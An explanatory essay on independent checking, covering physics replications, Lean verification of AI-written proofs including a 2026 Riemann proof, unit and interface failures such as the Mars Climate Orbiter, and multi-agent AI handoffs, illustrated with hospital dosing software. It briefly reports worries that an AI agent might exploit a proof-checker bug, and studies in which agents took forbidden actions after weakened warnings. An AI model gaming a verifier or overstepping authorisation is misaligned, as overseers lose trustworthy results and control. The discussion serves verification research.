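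Chance can also produce agreement between experiments that have little in common. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. Neither excess was strong once physicists allowed for all the other masses at which one could have appeared, but two at nearly the same mass seemed much more convincing. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. By August 2016, both experiments had collected several times more data, and the excess had disappeared.

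The LHC experiments examine so many quantities that a few such coincidences are likely. If two AI systems search a hospital's records and both find a weak benefit for patients over 65, the hospital should ask how many other groups they examined, then test the over-65 group in new records. If both systems first searched the same records, they may have found the same chance pattern.

### When separate results disagree

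If two routes give different results, either at least one contains an error or they measure slightly different things. Finding out which may take years.

In 2022, the CDF collaboration at Fermilab published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. It found 80,433 ± 9 MeV (a unit of particle mass), while standard theory predicted about 80,357. In 2024, the CMS experiment announced 80,360 ± 10, close to the prediction. The difference between the two measurements is more than five times their combined uncertainty, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. ATLAS had also obtained a value close to the prediction, but a majority of results cannot identify the mistake, especially since ATLAS and CMS use the same accelerator. When CMS announced its result, nobody had found an error in CDF's analysis that explained the gap.

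Physicists can sometimes make progress by testing what else would follow if a result were true. The LSND and MiniBooNE experiments detected more of one type of neutrino than standard theory allowed. A fourth type of neutrino could explain the excess, but it would also make other neutrinos disappear at certain rates. Junk and Lyons report that four other experiments looked for those disappearances and ruled out the values needed to explain the LSND result. This weakened the proposed explanation, but the excess was still unexplained in 2021.

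A hospital cannot wait years to decide on a patient's dose, so it needs a safe response when calculations disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Similarly, the dosing software could make the pump wait for a pharmacist if two calculations of the dose differ by more than 10%. But this would not help if both calculations contained the same error.

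### Choosing a second route for AI work

The best second route depends on which error the organiser is most worried about, because each option leaves something shared.

| Second route | Errors it can reveal | Errors both routes may still share |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, run again | Random slips | The model's misconceptions, the instructions, the data |
| Another model | Some of the first model's misconceptions | Common misconceptions, the instructions, the data |
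| Another method | Wrong formulas, programming mistakes, poor assumptions | The instructions, the data |
| Other data | Chance patterns, faults in one set of records | The method and its assumptions |
| A calculation by a person | Mistakes that are common among AI models | The data, errors in reference books |

Suppose the hospital wants a second way to check that the software calculates the right dose of vancomycin. It could ask another model to write the same program, which would be quick and might reveal a coding mistake. However, both models may have learned the kidney formula from the same textbooks, and they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

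A pharmacist could instead calculate doses by hand for 20 patients, including some who are very old, very heavy or seriously ill. She should finish before seeing the software's doses, since people who saw a model's answer in earlier experiments tended to follow it. People's mistakes also seem to overlap less than AI models' mistakes do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' forecasting errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That difference may not carry over to pharmacology, but it is a reason to have a person carry out at least one of the routes.

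Suppose the software recommends 1,500 mg for a very heavy patient and the pharmacist's answer is 1,000 mg. The organiser should compare the intermediate figures to find where the calculations first differ, because averaging the two doses would hide the problem. She might discover that the software used the patient's actual weight in the kidney formula, while the pharmacist used the weight expected for someone of that height. Neither calculation contains an arithmetic error, so the organiser can ask a pharmacologist which weight is safer to use.

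However, the software and the pharmacist both relied on the laboratory's kidney test. If the laboratory's machine gives readings that are too low, both will overestimate how well the kidneys are working and recommend too high a dose. The hospital could catch this by measuring the drug in patients' blood after a cautious first dose and comparing it with the predicted amount. As with the neutrinos, this would test a consequence of the claim. Records from another hospital with its own laboratory would provide a further check.

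Checking the same work by a different method can help even when the model stays the same. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested AI models as proof checkers using 12 differently worded prompts, some of which told the model to be extremely sceptical or to look for one type of mistake. Combining the results substantially reduced the number of errors that each model missed. Stricter prompts also rejected more correct proofs, so somebody has to review the objections. In mathematics, a formal proof in a language such as Lean is a more distinct second method.

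If the budget covers only two models, a method from Gorbett and colleagues can expose some of their shared mistakes before any specialist is involved. The organiser asks each model, in separate conversations, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true. For example, the claim might be that a late blood sample raises the next dose, and the opposite that it does not. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false. The contradictions alone, without an answer key, were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

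Few hospitals could check all 60 claims in the table by a second route. The kidney formula is a good candidate for one because a dozen other claims depend on it. For each claim checked this way, the table should list what the two routes share, such as a model, a set of instructions or a laboratory, so that a reader can see which errors comparing them would not have caught.

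## Having a program check what people cannot read

The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann proof without reading it because Alpöge had released it as a formal proof. People still had to make sure that the checking program worked and that the theorem it checked was the Riemann hypothesis.

### How the checking works

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes all of them, down to the basic rules of logic. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how small these steps are. Let S(n) be the number after n, so that 1 = S(0), 2 = S(1), 3 = S(2) and 4 = S(3). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

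2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4.

Each equality follows from one definition or one rule, so a program can check it by matching symbols. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Lean also has much larger tools for finding proofs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Someone who relies on the kernel has to trust it, the axioms (the assumptions the proof starts from), the definitions and the final statement, but doesn't have to follow the proof or trust its author. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He still depends on others, in Hardwig's sense, but anyone can rerun the program, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

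Kernels can have bugs, and some past bugs in Lean's allowed proofs that 0 = 1 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual precaution is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

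### Proofs too long for referees

Mathematicians had trouble checking long proofs well before AI wrote any. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, proved Kepler's conjecture that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 250 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write a formal version, completed in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

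The classification of finite simple groups was even harder to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. By the early 1980s, group theorists believed they had a complete list. Their proof filled more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers by about 100 authors. However, one case depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with more than 1,000 pages of new argument.

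Mathematicians are sometimes unsure of their own proofs. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked Kevin Buzzard whether Lean could check one of Scholze's proofs, because it was so complicated that he might have missed something (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

AI has greatly reduced the work these checks take. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in September 2026, came to 13 million lines and took 11 days. AI systems can also translate old papers into Lean. Zeilberger (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's translation of one of his papers exposed a faulty step that the referees had missed. The result was true and the fix was easy. He suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they already believed the conclusion.

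### Three AI results from 2026

Some AI results are easy to check without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample on July 19 and said Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

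In 1946 Paul Erdős made the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and the result needed expert readers to check it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). They could do this because the proof was short enough to read and used mathematics they could follow.

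Neither method would have worked for the Riemann proof. The archive has 17.4 million lines by Aaronson's count. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that it contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

A proof that people can read is not necessarily easier to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

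### Who checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before the release, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The communities that certified the Riemann proof used these questions as their criteria.

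Volunteers shared the work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code first, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the results, which Sutherland published as they came in. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that started from Alpöge's original archive. Bartosz Naskręcki set up a public page recording who had checked what, much like the last column of a claim table.

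| What had to be true | Who checked it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory | They read the statement and its definitions |
| The code compiles | Sutherland, DeDeo, Rubinstein and dozens of others | They each compiled all 175,187 files |
| The proof uses no extra axioms | Sutherland and Rubinstein | They had Lean list the axioms behind each theorem |
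| The code proves that exact statement | The Lean community and Sutherland | They compared the two with Comparator and con-leche |
| Every step is valid | Sutherland, Rubinstein and others | They ran Lean's kernel and several independent ones |

The fastest kernel, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. No checker rejected the proof, though a few runs failed for technical reasons. Older versions of two checkers could not handle one construction in the proof, and five files hit a time limit in a third checker but passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

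The sources disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof by November 21. The Lean and Mathlib communities listed it among the programs that had, but Maier reports that the run was still going the next morning. This makes little difference to the result, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and independent kernels had accepted the export.

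Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to help run their checks, even though Claude had helped write the proof. The kernels checked the argument itself; relying on Claude to judge it would have been a serious weakness. Both mathematicians also published files that let others repeat the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It proves the same five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements. Rubinstein reports that six kernels had accepted it by the next day, after a run of five hours.

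### What people still have to read

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what mathematicians intended, so a person has to read it. The formal Riemann hypothesis is short. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The condition on n excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function is known to be zero. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where it normally has no value.

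A small mistake could make this statement trivial. If someone let n be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n, namely n = −s/2 − 1, so the condition would exclude every zero of the function. The theorem would then be true because it applied to nothing, and a few lines would prove it.

Alpöge took this statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. As with a blind analysis, nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit this proof. Three other theorems in the release, about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, lack that protection. Their statements were written for the release, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, so they needed a separate reading.

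Definitions can take much longer to read than the statement that uses them. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the final statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no infinite family. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a faulty definition left one of these groups off the list, the theorem would be false and should have no proof. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

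Extra axioms are easier to find. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom and prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A statement can look right even to a mathematician who reads it carefully. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI system formalises it like this:

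For every natural number n, there are different primes p and q, both greater than n, such that q − p ≤ 2.

Suppose the twin prime conjecture is written in Lean as "for every natural number n, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than n, with q − p ≤ 2." This can be proved without proving the conjecture, because natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. For n = 1,000, an AI system can choose p = 1,013 and q = 1,009. These primes differ by 4, but Lean calculates q − p as 0, which meets the condition. Choosing the larger prime as p works for every n, because there are infinitely many primes. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the twin prime conjecture would still be open. Adding the condition p < q would fix the statement, since two different primes greater than 2 must differ by at least 2.

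A mistake can also make a statement false. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, but an AI system asked to prove or disprove it could quickly disprove it and appear to have disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Published proofs have had similar problems. *MENTA v6* (González, May 2025) announced a formal proof, with no gaps, that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a comment in the code that described the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder, and a theorem about a placeholder doesn't establish anything about the real function.

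Sometimes the formal proof is sound but covers less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that 290 of the theorems OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem was only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed it had.

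The formal proof may also use a different argument from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from that argument cannot rely on the Lean proof to confirm that the step is correct.

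Even so, formal checking has a good record. Aaronson noted on November 20 that no AI result with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs, had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

### Counting solved problems

The project Left to Solve shows how much the meaning of a count of accepted proofs depends on the statements being proved. It lists mathematical problems for volunteers' AI agents to work on, and a proof checker accepts or rejects their submissions. Soon after its launch in late November 2026, the site reported 368 accepted proofs, all from the previous 24 hours. It reported that most were of known results and that no open problems had been solved. Within days, Tom's Guide ran the headline *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo objected in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that many of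 the accepted proofs addressed the wrong questions.

DeMillo doesn't give a figure for these, but later numbers from the project show why the headline count should be read with care. 林 (2026) reports in *開源平台 Left to Solve 靠分散式 AI 解出逾 2.5 萬道數學題* that the project had accepted proofs for 25,004 of its 62,712 problems by December 8. Only 3,093 of those, about one in eight, were open problems whose formal statements had passed a strict check. The other 21,911 proofs may be valid, but each is for a problem that was not open or a statement that had not passed that check.

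A listing can also be named after a famous problem but cover only a special case of it. The site's "quickest wins" included the simplest case of Chowla's conjecture, which concerns patterns in the prime factors of whole numbers. Mathematicians have known that case for more than a century, so a proof of it would not bring anyone much closer to proving the full conjecture.

AI systems did worse when an expert chose the problems. Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and he and Adamczewski gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them, and the others solved none. Newer models may do better, but the contrast shows that open problems vary widely in difficulty.

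### From software to patients

A program's instructions are as exact as a theorem, but they run on physical hardware. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a formal proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so a faulty chip could still make the system fail.

The hospital could ask for a similar proof of claim 23 in its table, that the dosing software ignores kidney tests more than 24 hours old. But someone would first have to decide whether to count a test's age from when the blood is drawn or from when the result is reported. If blood is drawn at 8 a.m. on Monday and the result is reported at 2 p.m., then at 10 a.m. on Tuesday the sample is 26 hours old but the result is only 20 hours old. Software that counts from the report could pass a formal check and still use a test that the pharmacologist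 considers out of date. The hospital would also have to require that the software use the latest valid test, because software that ignored every kidney test would satisfy the claim as written.

Claim 52, that a late blood sample cannot lead to a harmful dose, is harder to formalise. The hospital could define "harmful" as a drug level above some limit and write equations for how the body clears the drug. A program could then prove that the level in the equations never exceeds the limit, but this would not show that the equations are accurate for real patients. Similarly, engineers can prove that a beam will hold if its steel has a certain strength, but somebody still has to test the steel.

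Claim 7 is that the formula predicts how fast patients' kidneys clear the drug. A program can check the algebra, but a pharmacologist has to compare the predictions with measurements from patients like the hospital's own.

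## Checking the joins between specialties

A system can be dangerous even when every row of its claim table passes its check. Suppose the pharmacologist approves a vancomycin dose of 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, which is 1,050 mg for a 70 kg patient. The software stores this as "dose: 15" and sends the number to the pump, which reads it as the total dose in milligrams. The patient gets only 15 mg, which leaves the infection untreated.

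The pharmacologist finds nothing wrong, because 15 mg per kilogram is a sound dose. The device engineer orders 15 mg from the pump and measures an output within 5% of that. The error is at a join, a point where one specialty's result becomes another's input. Here, 15 mg per kilogram was read as 15 mg in total. An upper limit on the pump's dose would not catch the error, because the dose is too small. Even a test of the whole system would miss it if the programmer had set the imaginary patient's weight to 1 kg, since both readings then give the same dose.

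### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it in September 1999, as it fired its engine to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver operated it, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and sometimes fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that a written specification required this figure in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated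 every push by that factor.

Much of the work on either side of this join was sound. The spacecraft's software did the same calculation in the right units, and the navigators' software read the file as the specification required. But neither the programmers nor the testers of the ground program had used the specification properly, according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end.

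The navigators also knew too little about the spacecraft. They had joined shortly before launch, had not attended the design reviews, and assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier one. Its thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as they expected, because sunlight on its lopsided solar panels kept turning it. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter every day to cancel this effect, but dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

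The navigators couldn't use the thruster files for four months because of formatting errors, but within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong. However, they could only measure motion along the line between the orbiter and Earth, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. They discussed the problem by email instead of reporting it through the formal process. The orbiter was also sending its own calculations to Earth, which might have exposed the error, but the navigators did not learn about them until long after launch.

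The orbiter should have passed 226 km above Mars. An hour before it arrived, the estimate had fallen to as little as 110 km, and the lowest altitude it could survive was 80 km. It came within about 57 km of the surface. Four days later, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and the cause was found two days after that. The operations project had no systems engineers, whose job would have included coordinating the two teams.

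### OPERA's early neutrinos

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos went from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 million nanoseconds to cover the 730 km, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner.

Specialists had carefully checked the distance and the clocks. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes a surveying campaign that established the distance to within 20 cm, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond. The Swiss national metrology institute calibrated the satellite link between the clocks at the two sites in 2008. Its German counterpart checked the link in 2011 and found a discrepancy of only 2.3 nanoseconds.

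But the time signal still had to travel from the surface to the detector's main clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The OPERA team had measured this delay in 2006 and 2007 and got 40,996 nanoseconds both times. In August 2008, before the neutrino measurements began, a badly connected cable started letting less light through. The electronics then took longer to register each pulse, which added about 73 nanoseconds to the delay. The physicists kept using the old figure, so the neutrinos' journey seemed to take less time than it did. The detector's clock also ran slightly fast, which partly cancelled the first error. Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that the two faults together produced an error of about 60 nanoseconds.

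The team found the longer delay when it measured the fibre again in December 2011. The physicist Matt Strassler asked why nobody had repeated this measurement since 2007. The metrology institutes had checked the satellite link, and the team's 2007 fibre measurement was correct at the time, but nobody checked the connection during the years that mattered. In the autumn of 2011 the team had also timed neutrinos from very short bursts of protons. This was a good test of the statistical analysis, but it used the same fibre and clock.

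A neighbouring experiment showed when the fault began. The LVD detector is in the same laboratory, about 160 m from OPERA, and particles called muons occasionally fly sideways through the mountain and cross both detectors. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) compared the times the two experiments had recorded for 306 muons since 2007. OPERA's times had shifted by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and shifted back after the repair. The two teams only had to exchange the time of each muon, and most of the data already existed when OPERA made its announcement. With the faults corrected, the neutrinos' speed was consistent with the speed of light.

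### BICEP2 and the dust

In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant, and gravitational waves from that expansion would leave such a pattern. But dust in our galaxy can produce a similar one, because the grains line up with the galaxy's magnetic field and give off polarised light.

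*BICEP2 I* (2014) describes how the team thoroughly checked its instrument by splitting the data in many ways, simulating the detectors' flaws and comparing the pattern with data from two related instruments. The physicists correctly concluded that the signal came from the sky.

To find out how much of the signal came from dust, the BICEP2 physicists needed a map of polarised dust, but none was public, although the Planck satellite team was about to release one. They instead used several models, most of which set the polarised share of the dust's light at around 5%, a typical value. The predicted dust signal depends on the square of this share, so raising it to about 13% would increase that signal roughly sixfold, enough to explain everything BICEP2 had seen. The physicists said in their paper that public data could not rule this out, but they still favoured gravitational waves.

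*Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) pointed out how much the conclusion depended on this one input. An early version of the BICEP2 paper also used a dust model apparently based on digitised presentation slides, according to *Cosmic backgrounds of relic gravitons and their absolute normalization* (2014). That paper called for closer cooperation between the two teams, which already shared some members.

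Neither team could settle the question alone. BICEP2's measurements were very sensitive, but mainly at one frequency, where dust and gravitational waves are hard to tell apart. Planck had also observed a frequency at which dust is about 25 times brighter, but its measurements of that patch of sky were noisier. When the teams combined their data, they found strong evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves, as *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reports.

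### Four kinds of fault

The faults in these cases fall into four groups, and the dosing system could have any of them.

| Fault | In the three cases | In the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| Units or definitions differ | The orbiter's thruster data were in pound-seconds | The pump reads a dose per kilogram as a total dose |
| An assumption holds in one field but not in the next | The navigators expected the orbiter to behave like an earlier spacecraft | The statistician treats missing blood tests as random, but staff test sicker patients more often |
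| Someone uses a result outside its valid range | The BICEP2 team applied a typical dust value to an unusual patch of sky | The software applies a formula based on adults to a child |
| A question belongs to no field | Nobody was checking whether OPERA's fibre delay had changed | Nobody has decided what the software should assume if a nurse stops the pump halfway through a dose |

A program can detect mismatched units if both specialists state them, and it can reject a patient who falls outside a formula's valid range if somebody has recorded that range. False assumptions are harder to find because they look normal to the people who make them. A statistician who assumes that the gaps in the data are random has no reason to question this until a nurse explains which patients get tested.

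A question that belongs to no field may have no row in the claim table, so nobody can mark it as failed. The organiser can look for such questions by asking each specialist what they expect the others to have dealt with. For example, the hospital has found one if the programmer expects the pump to report an interrupted dose and the device engineer expects the software to work it out.

### How many joins there are

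Checking pairs of fields is not enough, because some faults, such as the overdose that a late blood sample could cause, involve three fields at once. With n fields there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three. Going from five fields to ten therefore raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45 and the number of groups of three from 10 to 120.

If every pair and every triple of specialists met for an hour, five specialists would spend 50 person-hours in meetings (10 pairs × 2 people + 10 triples × 3 people), and ten would spend 450. Doubling the number of specialists would therefore multiply the hours by nine, not counting meetings of four or more.

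Fortunately, many of these groups have nothing to discuss. The organiser can find the joins that matter by going down the claim table's "depends on" column and marking each place where a claim relies on another specialty's result. In the dosing system, this might leave five pairs:

- Statistics and pharmacology share the prediction of how fast a patient clears the drug.
- Pharmacology and software share the dose.
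- Software and device engineering share the commands to the pump.
- Nursing and software share the patient's weight and the times of blood samples.
- Device engineering and nursing share the pump's alarms and interruptions.

Meetings for these five pairs, and for the four claims that need three specialties, would take 22 person-hours. The statistician and the device engineer exchange nothing directly, so that pair can skip its meeting.

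If even 22 hours is too many, the organiser should start with the joins where an error could do the most harm and nothing later would reveal it. For example, a wrong dose goes straight into a vein, but a nurse would probably notice a confusing alarm. The column will still miss some joins, because one specialty can affect another without sending it any data. The orbiter's engineers, for instance, made the navigators' job harder when they dropped the daily flip.

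### Handoffs between AI agents

Developers often divide a large task among several AI agents, so even a design written entirely by AI can have joins where one agent might misread another's units. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of more than 200 tasks in seven multi-agent systems. About 37% of the failures came from problems between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing context. Another 42% came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles.

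*AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 errors at handoffs between agents into four types. Corrupted intermediate results made up 37%, missing information 29%, ambiguous references 27%, and mismatches between the task and the agent's role or abilities 7%. The paper suggests that agents ask a short question when a handoff is unclear. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that they may otherwise invent the missing details. For example, an agent told to "set the dose to 15", with no unit given, could easily supply the wrong one.

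Sometimes the information exists but never reaches the agent that needs it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies 1,430 runs in which agents mishandled evidence or tool output. In 300 of them, the relevant result was available, but an agent ignored it or did not share it. The cause can also be an ordinary bug. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the program saved the user's message only after the handoff, so the second agent never received the task.

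A warning can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied 1,296 cases in which one AI agent had correctly recognised that something had to happen before an action could go ahead. In one example, a document needed security approval before anyone could send it outside the company. The handoff described the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document.

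When the researchers passed on the original warning directly, it was never weakened or lost, and no agent took a forbidden action. When the warning went through several rounds of summarising, 97% of the handoffs weakened or lost it, and the final agent took a forbidden action 32% of the time. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to deal with, 77% weakened or lost the warning, and the final agent took a forbidden action 61% of the time. The researchers chose kinds of handoff that might weaken a warning and used invented office tasks, so these rates don't show how often warnings get lost in ordinary work.

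Sun and colleagues also tested two repairs on a set of handoffs, most of them damaged, which had led to forbidden actions 85% of the time. Restoring the full warning reduced this to zero. Telling the final agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%, but 95% of the handoffs still contained a weakened warning. Someone who looked only at the final action would have thought the system was working well, and a later agent without that instruction could still have taken a forbidden action.

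These studies concern errors made by AI agents, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether AI helps people find errors at joins. AI could plausibly help with the simplest kind, because a model can read the documents on both sides. The organiser could ask it to list every quantity that passes from one field to another, with the unit and definition each side uses, and the specialists could check that list quickly. The model should leave a blank wherever a document gives no unit, because a plausible guess would hide a gap that the specialists need to see.

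### Remedies and what they cost

An interface agreement is a written statement of what passes across a join, with a named owner on each side. For the dose, it might define the number as the total milligrams for one infusion, already multiplied by body weight, and require it to be between 250 and 3,000 for adults. The pharmacologist would be responsible for what the number means, and the device engineer for how the pump reads it. A program could use the range to reject a dose of 15 automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that AI agents use a fixed format for handoffs instead of free text, so that software can check that nothing is missing.

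Warnings also need a fixed format. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the full warnings said that the action must stop, what had to happen before it could go ahead, who could resolve the problem and what to do in the meantime. For the dosing system, a warning might say that the software must not calculate a dose without a recent kidney test, that a doctor can order the test, and that a pharmacist will set the dose until the result arrives.

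An agreement may take only an hour or two to write, but somebody has to keep it up to date and compare it with the data the two sides actually exchange. The orbiter was lost even though its specification was correct. NASA's investigators recommended auditing all the data passed between the two teams on the next mission and having the ground software's users sign off on it.

Paired checkers can find faults that nobody thought to write down. Two specialists from adjoining fields work through a few cases together, and each explains what they think the other's numbers mean. The pharmacologist would expect a 70 kg patient to receive 1,050 mg, and the device engineer would see 15 mg on the pump. Neither has to learn the other's field. In Wagenknecht's terms, the pharmacologist's dependence on the engineer becomes translucent for the one number they share, even if the rest of the engineer's work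 stays opaque to her. The method takes two experts' time for every join, and it fails if both make the same assumption.

A generalist can instead follow a few results through the whole system. For the dosing software, an experienced ward pharmacist could start with one patient's weight and blood test, write down every number and unit along the way, and end with the amount of drug that leaves the pump. She can ask a specialist about any step she doesn't understand. NASA's investigators wanted a mission systems engineer to connect the spacecraft, instrument and ground teams in a similar way.

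Each trace might take a day and covers only one path. If a fault affects 5% of patients, tracing five random patients would reveal it only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). The generalist should therefore choose unusual cases, such as a very heavy patient, one with failing kidneys and one whose infusion a nurse interrupts.

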